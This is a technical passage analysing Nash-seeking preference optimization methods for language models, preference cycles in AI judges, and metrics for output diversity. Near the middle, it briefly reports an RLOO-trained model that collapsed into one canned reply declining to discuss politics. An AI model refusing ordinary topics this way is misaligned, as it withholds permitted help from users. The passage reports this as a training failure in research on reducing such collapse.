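The proof starts from an indifference condition. If π* is the only equilibrium and uses every response, then its expected payoff, Σᵢ π*ᵢαᵢⱼ, must be the same for every response j the opponent might give. For this to remain true when a little of the target's probability moves from one response to another, f(x) + x·f′(x) must be constant, so f must have the form c₁/x + c₂. Substituting this into the indifference condition gives c₂ = C + (n − 1)c₁. The payoff then depends on n, which violates the second condition. Setting c₁ = 0 removes n but makes all payoffs equal, so every policy is an equilibrium.

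A designer who knew n could get around the theorem. One payoff that works is −π*ⱼ/π*ᵢ for different responses and n − 1 for identical ones. In the 51–49 case with two responses, the player earns 1 for giving the same response as the opponent, loses 0.96 for answering y₁ against y₂, and loses 1.04 for answering y₂ against y₁. Answering y₁ 51% of the time then earns zero on average against either response:

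Against y₁: 0.51 · 1 − 0.49 · 1.04 = 0
Against y₂: −0.51 · 0.96 + 0.49 · 1 = 0

For ordinary text this is no help. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ different responses of 100 tokens.

The theorem covers only the game without regularization, and Shi and colleagues leave open what a penalty or bonus could achieve. Under Bradley–Terry, if the payoff is the log-odds of the preference, which equals r(y) − r(y'), and each player gets an entropy bonus of weight 1, the opponent's choice only adds a constant to the player's payoff. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)), exactly as preference matching requires. This avoids the theorem's limit, but the opponent no longer affects the result, and the diversity comes entirely from the entropy bonus, as it does in the method of Xiao and colleagues.

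A defender can also question whether a policy should have to match the population's proportions. A policy can produce varied outputs without matching them, and exact matching is not always desirable. If 10% of people prefer a wrong answer to the right one, a policy that matches those proportions gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

Another of Shi and colleagues' results matters more in practice. Suppose Ψ is continuous at 1/2 and always selects a majority winner when there is one. Then the equilibrium is guaranteed to mix responses when there is no majority winner if and only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t. If the two sides are equal for every t, the mixture also stays within the top group of responses. A preference model satisfies this equality if its probabilities for "y over y'" and "y' over y" add up to 1, which several models in use, including PairRM, do not guarantee.

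For example, suppose three responses form a cycle with 70–30 majorities, and a fourth loses 45–55 to each of them. In contests within the cycle, the preference model correctly gives the winner 0.7 but gives the loser 0.1 instead of 0.3. It gives the fourth response 0.45 against each of the others. Against an even mix of the first three, each of those three scores (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.1)/3 = 0.43, while the fourth scores 0.45. The best guaranteed score now comes from always giving the fourth response, even though it loses to every other. Developers can fix this by querying the model in both orders and averaging the results, which here gives 0.8 and 0.2 within the cycle.

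### From the multiplicative update to SPPO's loss

Even where the equilibrium is a mixture, training may not end there. SPPO starts from the self-play update described earlier, known as the multiplicative weights update. If Zₜ is the sum by which the update divides so that the new probabilities add up to 1, taking logarithms gives the change that it prescribes for each response:

log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η · P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Zₜ

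No one can compute Zₜ directly, because it is a sum over every possible text. SPPO replaces log Zₜ with η/2. The current policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself, so the average of η · P(y ≻ πₜ) over its own responses is η/2, and for a small step size log Zₜ is close to that average. At a mixed equilibrium the replacement is exact. A neural network cannot set each response's probability separately, so SPPO trains it to come as close as possible to the prescribed change on sampled responses:

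minimize over π: E[(log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η · (P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2))²], with y drawn from πₜ

With η = 1, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons has a target of 0.2, which means multiplying its probability by 1.22. A response that wins 30% has a target of −0.2.

This loss is thus a reasonable approximation of the update. The more serious problem is that the update's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, not to the final one.

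### The last policy and the average policy

In the earlier worked example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 70%. The equilibrium of this cycle gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The table shows the results of the exact update, starting from equal probabilities, with η = 2. Distances are KL divergences from the equilibrium, KL(π*‖π), and each average includes the starting policy.

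| Round | Latest policy (A / B / C) | Distance | Average policy so far (A / B / C) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.087 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.087 |
| 3 | 29% / 47% / 24% | 0.102 | 31% / 40% / 29% | 0.089 |
| 9 | 37% / 56% / 7% | 0.126 | 31% / 50% / 19% | 0.080 |
| 18 | 68% / 28% / 4% | 0.152 | 42% / 46% / 12% | 0.033 |
| 27 | 70% / 11% / 19% | 0.179 | 52% / 36% / 11% | 0.013 |
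| 36 | 22% / 32% / 46% | 0.253 | 50% / 32% / 18% | 0.001 |

B gains at first because it wins so often against C. Once B is common, A does well against it and takes over. C then gains because A is common, and the policy completes a full cycle around round 36. By then it is almost three times as far from the equilibrium as it was at the start, but the average policy has nearly reached the equilibrium. At round 27, an opponent that always answered C would beat the latest policy 61% of the time. At round 36, no opponent could beat the average policy more than about 50.5% of the time.

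The outward drift is not an accident of these numbers. For a cycle whose equilibrium uses every response, the update satisfies

KL(π*‖πₜ₊₁) = KL(π*‖πₜ) + log E[exp(η · (P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2))], with y drawn from πₜ

The quantity P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2 averages to zero under πₜ, because the policy ties with itself. The average of its exponential is therefore at least 1, with equality only if every response wins half the time. This makes the last term positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, so each round moves the policy farther from it. The distance grows without limit, so at any late stage at least one response has a probability near zero.

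Developers release the last policy. The general self-play procedure that Tang and colleagues describe returns the policy from the final round. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list as a limitation that their analysis guarantees that the average policy converges, while developers evaluate the last one. To release the average, a developer would have to store the model from every round and pick one at random for each prompt. Munos and colleagues regard the memory this takes as a serious obstacle for language models.

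Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that training against a single opponent makes a policy oscillate and explore narrowly. Their method uses a weighted set of earlier policies as opponents in each update, but their convergence guarantee still covers only the average policy.

In SPPO's defense, its training stops after three rounds, long before the policy completes a full cycle, and the latest policy at round 3 in the table is still well mixed. But the average policy at that point is no closer to the equilibrium than the starting policy was, so most of the variety comes from the starting policy, not the game. Larger steps also make the swings happen sooner. With η = 5, three rounds of the same calculation reduce C to 9%.

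### Nash-MD and magnetic mirror descent

Some algorithms make the last policy converge by pulling it toward the reference policy μ in every round. In Nash-MD, the blended opponent mentioned earlier also serves as the starting point of the update:

πₜ^μ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)
πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ^μ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ^μ))

Here τ is the weight of the KL penalty in the game and η is the step size. Munos and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance to the regularized equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ and then adds at most 2η². If the step size at round t is 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

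*Magnetic mirror descent*, an algorithm for two-player games by Sokota and colleagues, keeps the current policy as the opponent and adds the pull to the update. With a reverse KL penalty, this gives

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [πₜ(y) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ))]^(1/(1 + ητ))

The reference policy is the "magnet". Tang and colleagues base RSPO on a generalized version that also allows other penalties. If η is no larger than τ, the bound on the distance is multiplied by 1/(1 + ητ) each round.

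Both algorithms stop the outward spiral, but they converge to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. In the worked example with a uniform reference policy, τ = 0.1 gives A, B and C probabilities of about 37%, 44% and 20%. B is the most common answer, as it would be under the fitted reward, whereas A is the most common in the original equilibrium. At τ = 0.01, the probabilities are about 49%, 35% and 16%, close to the original equilibrium.

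A small τ, however, weakens the guarantee. For Nash-MD at τ = 0.1, the bound is 800/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 would take about 8,000 rounds. At τ = 0.01, the bound is 80,000/(T + 1), and the same guarantee would take about 800,000 rounds. For magnetic mirror descent with η = τ = 0.1, three rounds lower the bound by 3%. Actual convergence may be much faster than these worst-case bounds, but even in their idealized setting, the theorems guarantee nothing about a policy after three rounds.

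Defenders can fairly claim that these algorithms answer the objection about cycling, because the regularized equilibrium is unique. Even tied responses have definite probabilities, and when all responses tie, those probabilities match the reference policy's. But that variety comes from the penalty, and RLHF with a KL penalty treats equal rewards the same way.

### DNO and INPO beside DPO

DNO's practical loss is DPO's with one change in the formula. Where DPO has β log(π(y)/μ(y)) for each response, DNO has β log(π(y)/πₜ(y)), so the current policy takes the place of the fixed reference policy:

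maximize over π: E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/πₜ(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/πₜ(y⁻)))]

DNO also replaces DPO's fixed dataset with a teacher's answers and new samples generated in each round. Developers can make all of these changes to DPO without framing training as a game, and an iterative DPO that also updates its reference policy has the same loss as DNO.

The moving reference tends to reduce variety. Suppose that the same reward r describes the preferences in every round and that training solves each round exactly. One round gives π₁ ∝ μ · exp(r/β), and the next multiplies π₁ by the same factor again. After three rounds the result is

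π₃ ∝ μ · exp(3r/β),

which is what a single round would produce with a third of the penalty. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, then at β = 1 the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely after one round and 20 times as likely after three. New samples and a teacher's answers may push in the other direction by bringing in responses that the fixed dataset lacked.

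A comparison of DNO with ordinary DPO therefore can't isolate the effect of the Nash target, because the teacher could make DNO's answers more varied and the moving reference could make them less varied. A useful comparison would give both methods the same samples, judge and reference policy in every round, but train one on win rates and the other on fitted scores. It would also include prompts for which the preferences form a cycle.

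INPO has a stronger claim to the Nash label, although it too learns from winner–loser pairs. Writing κ for the weight that keeps each update near the current policy, its loss is

minimize over π: E[(log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − (τ/κ) log(μ(y⁺)/μ(y⁻)) − (1 − τ/κ) log(πₜ(y⁺)/πₜ(y⁻)) − 1/(2κ))²]

The two middle terms blend the reference policy with the current one, as Nash-MD does. The last term pushes the policy to favor the winner by a fixed amount, so the margin comes from averaging over repeated labels. If y beats y' in 60% of comparisons, the push is +1/(2κ) in those and −1/(2κ) in the other 40%, for an average of 0.1/κ. The average reflects the margin only if the labels vary as people's choices do. If a judge always names the majority's choice as the winner, a 51–49 split produces the same push as a unanimous vote. Shi and colleagues prove that a cycle would still lead to a mixed equilibrium when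 the payoff depends only on which response wins. But in the worked example, the mixture would become 1/3 each, regardless of the margins.

Tang and colleagues criticize DNO and INPO on different grounds, arguing that a pairwise loss rewards a wider gap between winner and loser even if the winner's own probability falls. SPPO avoids this by setting a separate target for each response.

### SPPO and INPO as adversarial imitation

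Li and colleagues offer an account of these methods in which a Nash equilibrium between policies plays no part. In *adversarial imitation learning*, one player searches for a reward that separates an expert's behavior from a learner's, and the other changes the learner's behavior to earn that reward. SPPO has no expert, so the preference model takes that role. Let w be a response's win rate against the current policy. Each sampled response counts as a good example with weight w and as a bad example with weight 1 − w. The reward player then solves

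maximize over r: E[w · r(y) − (1 − w) · r(y) − (c/2) · r(y)²],

where c sets the penalty on large rewards. The solution is r(y) = (2w − 1)/c. Apart from scale, this is the target w − 1/2 in SPPO's loss. Li and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for INPO, using pairs of responses, and place iterative DPO in the same family with a different loss.

On this account, SPPO could keep more variety than iterative DPO for reasons unrelated to the equilibrium. SPPO's reward stays within ±1/c, so one round can change a response's probability only by a limited factor. DPO's loss has no such limit, because if one response wins every recorded comparison with another, the loss keeps falling as the first becomes more likely relative to the second. Training therefore keeps pushing the two apart until it ends.

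In the imitation account, the good examples are the policy's own samples, so training can only reweight answers that the policy still produces. In the table above, C recovers from 4% because the exact update always includes it. But with five samples per prompt, a response with 4% probability is missing about four times out of five, and the training data then don't show that C beats A. A language model may still learn something about C from similar prompts.

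The loss leaves the policy unchanged both at a mixed equilibrium and after a full collapse. At a mixed equilibrium, every response in use wins exactly half its comparisons, so the weights w and 1 − w are equal and the imitation game is also in equilibrium. Defenders can therefore point out that describing the loss as an imitation game does not refute the Nash description. But a fully collapsed policy produces only one response, which ties with itself, so the loss does not change it even if most people would prefer another answer.

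## Whether the preferences used in training contain cycles

Without a KL penalty, an equilibrium must be mixed only on prompts that have no winner, meaning a response that beats all the others. How common these prompts are depends on the preferences used in training, which usually come from PairRM or a larger language model. Most measurements count any cycle, including cycles among weaker responses on prompts that do have a winner. If there are no ties, every prompt without a winner has a cycle, so the cycle rate is an upper limit on the share of prompts where the equilibrium over the compared responses must be mixed.

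### Cycles that arise by chance

Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires at least two votes for each result, or six in all. A voter can agree with at most two of the three results, so each voter must agree with exactly two and disagree with a different one. This happens only when the voters' rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, which can be assigned to them in 6 ways. The reverse cycle can also occur in 6 ways, so if voters choose their rankings at random, the probability of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 1 in 18.

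The probability of having no majority winner rises with the number of responses, because a winner must beat every added rival too:

| Responses | Three voters, random rankings | Very many voters, random rankings | A coin toss for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% | 69% |

The chance of a cycle falls quickly as voters agree more. If each of three voters has a 50% chance of holding the ranking ABC and a 10% chance of holding each of the other five, a cycle appears 3.6% of the time. At 80% and 4%, it appears 0.8% of the time. In a large population where more than half hold the same ranking, the majority preference between any two options matches that ranking, so there can be no cycle.

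SPPO compares only five responses per prompt. Even if the rankings were random, one response would usually beat each of the other four. The theorem of Liu, Long and colleagues, by contrast, lets the number of responses grow without limit. A winner among five samples might lose to a sixth response the model could have written, but the update uses only the responses it compares. Suppose the possible answers fall into three types that form a cycle. If the policy produces each type a third of the time, five samples include all three types 62% of the time. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, that falls to 47%. SPPO's recipe uses each prompt in only one of its three rounds, so if the five samples miss a cycle, the prompt is not sampled again.

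### Noise and position bias in language-model judges

A judge can produce a cycle by accident. Suppose it has a fixed ranking A, B, C but gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Its verdicts then form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 4.75% for an error rate of 5% and 25% for a judge that chooses at random.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old models, judge three models' answers to each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. Independent errors in 4% to 9% of comparisons could produce those rates.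 GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% for every set of models, close to the rate coin tossing would produce.

Xu and colleagues then tested for position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, by checking whether all three verdicts on an instruction stayed the same when the answers swapped places. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of instructions failed this check. With GPT-4-Turbo, non-transitive preferences were much more common where order mattered, but some remained where it didn't. Those remaining cases are better evidence of real cycles, although a judge that is consistently wrong about one pair could produce the same pattern. The distinction hardly matters for Nash-seeking training, because the algorithm treats the preference model as correct, so a consistent mistake can force a mixture just as a human preference can.

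How often a judge reverses its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped also helps to distinguish noise from position bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) considers a judge that favors one answer with probability p in either order. Such a judge's two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first position with probability q reverses its verdict with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. A reversal rate above 50% therefore points to position bias, but a lower rate does not distinguish the two. The Llama and Qwen judges in the study had rates below 50%.

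More recent judges show cycle rates of the same order. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four candidate responses per prompt. It found a cycle in 5.0% of samples with GPT-5.2 and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2, whereas deciding each comparison by coin toss would give 62.5%. If four responses have a true order, a single wrong verdict creates a cycle in three of the six possible cases, and in one of those three the best response still beats all the others. Random errors in about 2% to 3% of comparisons could therefore explain all of these cycles. The paper attributes them mainly to random error, but its model of a judge assumes a true ranking, which rules out real cycles. The rate also depends on the judge's prompt. Qwen3-32B produced cycles in 2.3% of samples with a cautious prompt that often led to ties, and in 6.7% with a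 more decisive one.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) comes closer to SPPO's setting because it uses UltraFeedback, the source of SPPO's prompts. Llama-3-8B was intransitive on 10.8% of samples and Llama-3-70B on 7.6% when the order of presentation was varied. UltraFeedback's responses come from many different models, while SPPO compares samples from a single policy, which are likely to be closer in quality. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that close contests produce more cycles, so the rate during training could be higher. But none of these judges is PairRM, and noise also affects close contests the most.

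*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, but for a different quantity. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68% of *responses* belonged to a group with non-transitive links. The judge compared seven models' responses to each question, and a pair counted as tied if the verdict changed with the order. Suppose A beats B in both orders, but B ties with C and C ties with A. All three responses count toward the 68%, although neither B nor C beats A. A judge that notices only large differences in quality would produce many such groups.

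Both papers treat cycles as a defect and remove them. Yu and colleagues filtered out conflicting verdicts, about a fifth of the data, and fine-tuned judges on the rest. The judges' average agreement with human annotators rose from 66.5% to 67.1%. Agreement should have fallen if the discarded verdicts had mostly reflected real human preferences, though the change is small. The method in *Voting with the Graph* drops verdicts until the rest fit a single ranking, then trains the policy on that ranking. A Nash-seeking algorithm given these verdicts would have no cycles to turn into a mixture.

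### Cycles from combining several criteria

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) found at least one cycle in the majority preferences for 57% of its validation prompts. It used HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 human-annotated dialogues, to train a small reward model for each of the five qualities that annotators rated: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each reward model casts one vote when two responses are compared, with lower complexity and verbosity counting as better. The comparisons covered 20 responses per prompt, five from each of four models. Sampling noise and position bias can't explain the cycles, because the reward models score each response separately.

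Finding a cycle in 57% of prompts is a high rate, but 20 responses contain 1,140 possible triples. Five random rankings would put about 79 of them in a cycle on average, so almost every prompt would have one. The five qualities evidently agree far more than random rankings do. A third of the prompts had between one and nine cycles. If 20 responses contain only one cycle of three, it can occupy any of 18 places in the order, and there is no majority winner only if the cycle is at the top. The share of prompts without a winner may therefore be much lower than 57%. Some of the conflict between the five votes is also error, since the reward models for correctness, helpfulness and coherence were only 59% to 61% accurate.

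*Beyond Bradley–Terry Models* (2024) also gets cycles from multiple criteria, but it builds them deliberately from UltraFeedback's ratings. It ranks A above B on honesty, B above C on helpfulness, and C above A on honesty again. Its four sets of 216 to 363 cases can be used to test whether a preference model can represent a cycle, but they don't show how often cycles occur naturally.

Pásztor and colleagues also work out the Nash policy for three groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which make up 45%, 30% and 25% of people. The policy outputs A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. More people rank B first than C, but the policy outputs B a quarter as often.

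They see this randomness as a possible drawback where users need decisive answers. They propose instead a sequential game in which a Leader gives an answer and a Follower sees it before replying. Without a penalty, this game always has a solution in which neither player randomizes, and users get varied answers by asking again. If the three groups are equally common, a user who wants one particular answer gets it from the Nash policy within two draws 56% of the time and within three draws 70% of the time. With the Leader and Follower, these rates rise to 67% and 100%, because the Follower moves through the cycle without repeating an answer.

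Pásztor and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect evidence on collapse. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with Nash-MD-PG, a practical version of Nash-MD, and with RLOO, a reward-based method. The RLOO-trained model collapsed to one canned reply declining to discuss politics. They then drew several responses from each model, kept the best score on each quality, and compared it with the starting model's best from the same number of draws. The RLOO model's average win rate fell from 59% with one draw to 34% with five, while the Nash-MD-PG model's went from 73% to 72%. The Nash-trained model gained about as much from repeated draws as the starting model did, which suggests that its responses still varied. But they did not measure that variety directly or compare prompts with and without cycles. They also chose settings by win rate and ended up with a very weak KL penalty, so the RLOO model's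 collapse may be due more to its reward and that penalty than to RLOO not seeking a Nash equilibrium.

### Which prompts are likely to lack a winner

Cycles are hard to detect in human data because people must compare at least three responses to the same prompt in every pairing. A dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt cannot show a cycle. Even a large dataset may have too few comparisons. In one set of 4,030 jokes, five annotators judged each compared pair, but each joke appears in only 14 pairs, so most groups of three jokes lack at least one comparison.

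People can disagree sharply without their majority preferences forming a cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if options lie along a line, such as from political left to right, and each person prefers options closer to their own position, no other option beats the median person's favorite in a majority vote. Cycles are more plausible when people weigh several qualities differently, as they might with a short story's plot, humor and length. On a factual question, the correct answer should win if the judges recognize it.

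*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether the preferences of seven open-weight models violate *strong stochastic transitivity*. This condition requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, with four prompt wordings and each pair shown in both orders. Two tasks were factual (city populations and the half-lives of isotopes), one asked which joke was funnier, and one used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

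Preferences can violate the condition without forming a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C only 60%, the condition fails, but A is still the majority winner. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive overall.

To test whether noise could explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model that assumes a single underlying ranking, simulated 1,000 datasets from it, and compared the violations in the simulated and real data. With wording and order held fixed, every reported combination of language model and task had more violations than the simulations. The excess was largest on moral dilemmas for six of the seven language models. It was smaller on jokes than on half-lives for five of the six with results on both. These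 results fit the expectation for moral questions but not for humor, at least in language models' judgments. The items were short descriptions and jokes, not chatbot responses, so the comparison is only a partial guide to training prompts.

On factual questions, the violations seem to reflect confusion about the facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices fit a mixture of rankings in which Denver is sometimes the third-largest of the 50 cities and sometimes the 41st. If such confusion did create a cycle among the top-ranked answers, an equilibrium policy would preserve variety by sometimes giving wrong answers.

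Chawla and colleagues also fitted human votes on the Moral Machine dilemmas and found three patterns. In the largest, with 59% of the weight, voters protect children and pregnant women. In another, with 26%, they protect people of high status, and in the third, with 15%, they do neither. If everyone in the 59% followed one strict ranking, that ranking would decide every majority vote, so no cycle could exist. The fitted preferences are probabilistic, so a cycle remains possible, but people can evidently hold quite different values without making a mixed equilibrium necessary.

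### Cycles among paraphrases

Even a cycle among the most preferred outputs may not add diversity that a reader would notice. Suppose idea A has three wordings, each of which beats idea B 60% of the time, and quirks in the preference model make the wordings beat one another in a cycle with equal margins. The equilibrium gives each wording a third of the probability and B none, so ten samples would all express idea A.

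Near-copies of a response don't change how a maximal lottery divides probability between ideas, so a cycle among paraphrases can't add or remove an idea. This holds only approximately for real paraphrases because they don't match exactly, especially if the preference model favors longer wording.

Such cycles are plausible during training, because five samples from one policy may be near-copies and PairRM tends to be overconfident about near-identical responses. If its judgments on five paraphrases were stable but arbitrary, no response would beat all four others in 69% of those groups. Pásztor and colleagues describe similar paraphrasing in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with their own method. It answered every prompt with a short request for more information, in varied wording but with much the same content.

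Counting cycles would be more useful if researchers grouped responses by meaning, averaged the preference model's outputs across wordings and both orders of presentation, and then checked whether any group beats all the others.

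## How diversity is measured, and how the choice of metric changes the answer

Paraphrases also make diversity hard to measure in a trained model. Suppose two models each answer the question "How should I get to work?" four times:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | Ride your bike to work | You could take the bus |
| Response 2 | I would travel by bicycle | You could take the train |
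| Response 3 | Cycling there makes most sense | You could take the tram |
| Response 4 | Consider pedaling into the office | You could take the ferry |
| Distinct-2 (higher means more varied) | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Self-BLEU, up to word pairs (lower means more varied) | 0 | 0.77 |
| Distinct meanings | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Model A gives one piece of advice in four wordings, and Model B gives four pieces of advice in nearly the same wording. Model A scores as far more varied on Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU, but Model B scores higher on a count of meanings.

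### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The oldest of the common scores is the share of n-grams that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Model A's responses contain 16 word pairs, all different. Model B's also contain 16, but "you could", "could take" and "take the" recur in every response, so only 7 are different and the score is 7/16. Repetition within a single response also lowers the score, even if that response has nothing in common with the others.

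The score also falls as texts get longer, because common words such as "the" keep recurring. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different tokens, N, by the number one would expect if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely:

EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

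V is the vocabulary size and C is the total number of tokens. Across ten dialogue systems, the correction raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another.

The EAD correction has much less effect on the small samples that researchers draw for a single prompt. Sixteen responses of 100 tokens make 1,600 tokens. With the vocabulary of 30,522 that Liu and colleagues used, the expected number of distinct tokens under the formula is 1,559, so EAD is within 3% of the uncorrected score. Real text repeats tokens far more than the formula predicts, so most of the length bias remains.

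For K responses, the formula for Self-BLEU is

Self-BLEU = (1/K) · Σᵢ BLEU(yᵢ, the other K − 1 responses)

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, computes the fractions of a text's single words, word pairs and longer sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts. It combines these fractions in a geometric mean and penalizes texts shorter than the references. In each of Model B's responses, four of the five words and three of the four word pairs also occur in the other responses, so each response's BLEU score over words and word pairs is √(0.8 · 0.75) = 0.77.

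Self-BLEU rankings can change with the longest word sequence counted. In *Texygen* (2018), which introduced the metric, LeakGAN was more repetitive than TextGAN with sequences of up to two words (0.966 against 0.942), less repetitive with up to three (0.913 against 0.931), and more repetitive again with up to four (0.848 against 0.804). Comparing more responses also creates more chances of a match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that the original paper left the number of sentences unclear, and uses 1,000. Tang and colleagues use only 16 responses, so their values are not comparable with those from the older literature.

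### Comparing meanings

A sentence-embedding model converts each response y into a vector e(y), and texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The average embedding distance over all pairs of responses is

D = 2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(e(yᵢ), e(yⱼ))), summed over i < j

The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate the effective number of different responses. It ranges from 1, when all K responses are identical, to K, when all are unrelated.

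Embeddings reflect topic as well as content, so two essays on opposite sides of a tax proposal may have similar embeddings. To detect such differences, researchers often add a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which decides whether one text contradicts another or follows from it. More contradictions give a higher diversity score. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, add that developers usually train and test embedding models on human writing, so it is uncertain how reliable these models are on machine-generated text.

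Content-based scores measure the diversity of ideas better than word counts do, though imperfectly. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested diversity scores on sets of responses that crowd workers wrote. The sets always varied in wording but had either high or low diversity of content, and embedding-based scores were worse than human judges at telling the two kinds apart. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that content-based scores stayed accurate on both good and poor sentences, and that they agreed little with scores based on wording.

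A more direct approach sorts the responses into groups with the same meaning and counts the groups:

share of distinct meanings = number of different groups among the K responses / K

Computer programs can be sorted exactly. Shypula and colleagues ran each generated program on the same inputs and grouped programs that produced identical outputs. Sorting ordinary text requires a judgment about which responses are equivalent. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a classifier that prioritizes differences in meaning over differences in wording, taken from the diversity benchmark NoveltyBench. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) puts two responses in the same group if a language model judges that each follows from the other. It then computes *semantic entropy*, −Σ pₘ log₂ pₘ, where pₘ is the share of responses in group m.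 This entropy is 0 bits for Model A and 2 bits for Model B.

The weakness of counting distinct ideas is that the count depends on how strictly they are separated. "Take the bus" and "take the tram" are two ideas under a strict rule but one idea, public transport, under a loose one. A strict rule can make the count useless for long responses. Two 500-word essays almost never follow from each other in every detail, so nearly every essay forms its own group and every model scores close to the maximum.

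### Entropy of the policy

Researchers who can read a model's probabilities can measure the policy itself:

H(π | x) = −Σ π(y|x) · log₂ π(y|x), summed over all possible responses y

Researchers estimate entropy by sampling responses and averaging −log₂ π(y|x). This calculation treats each distinct text as a separate outcome, even when two texts mean the same thing. If Model A and Model B each choose among their four responses with equal probability, both have an entropy of 2 bits.

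Ahmed and colleagues break a response's entropy down into parts that explain the tie. When the text settles which idea it expresses, the formula reduces to

entropy of responses = entropy of ideas + entropy of wording once the idea is fixed

Model A's 2 bits all come from wording and Model B's all come from ideas.

Total entropy tends to grow with length, so many studies divide it by the number of tokens. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, did this for pairs of models before and after instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned models assigned high probability to their own outputs and much lower probability to human dialogue, while the pretrained models assigned about equal probability to both. This is good evidence of narrowing overall, but a per-token average barely reflects variety in ideas. If a 100-token answer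 begins with an even choice between two ideas, that choice contributes 0.01 bits per token. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from that of its finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

### The test battery of Kirk and colleagues

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set the pattern for later studies. They applied each metric D in two ways:

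per-prompt diversity = average over N prompts of D(K responses to that prompt)
across-prompt diversity = D(one response to each of the N prompts)

A policy that gives one fixed answer to each question has no per-prompt diversity, but its across-prompt diversity may be high if those answers differ from one another. Only the per-prompt score can show whether a trained policy is still mixed. The across-prompt score can reveal a style shared across questions, such as a stock opening.

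Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1 and measured their diversity with EAD (averaged over sequences of one to five words), Sentence-BERT embedding distance and NLI. The main test compared two versions of LLaMA-7B that summarize Reddit posts, one trained only on example summaries and the other also trained with PPO. PPO greatly reduced per-prompt diversity on EAD and embedding distance, but it reduced across-prompt diversity much less. Neither kind of diversity differed meaningfully on NLI. Strengthening the KL penalty lowered per-prompt diversity further, the opposite of what theory suggests.

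Initial tests on instruction following, the task that SPPO and similar methods target, showed no meaningful differences in diversity between models. Kirk and colleagues suspected that the metrics, which suit outputs of about a sentence, were the reason, and noted that RLHF models also tend to write longer answers. The battery's clearest result therefore comes from short summaries, and researchers can't assume that the metrics work equally well on chatbot answers.

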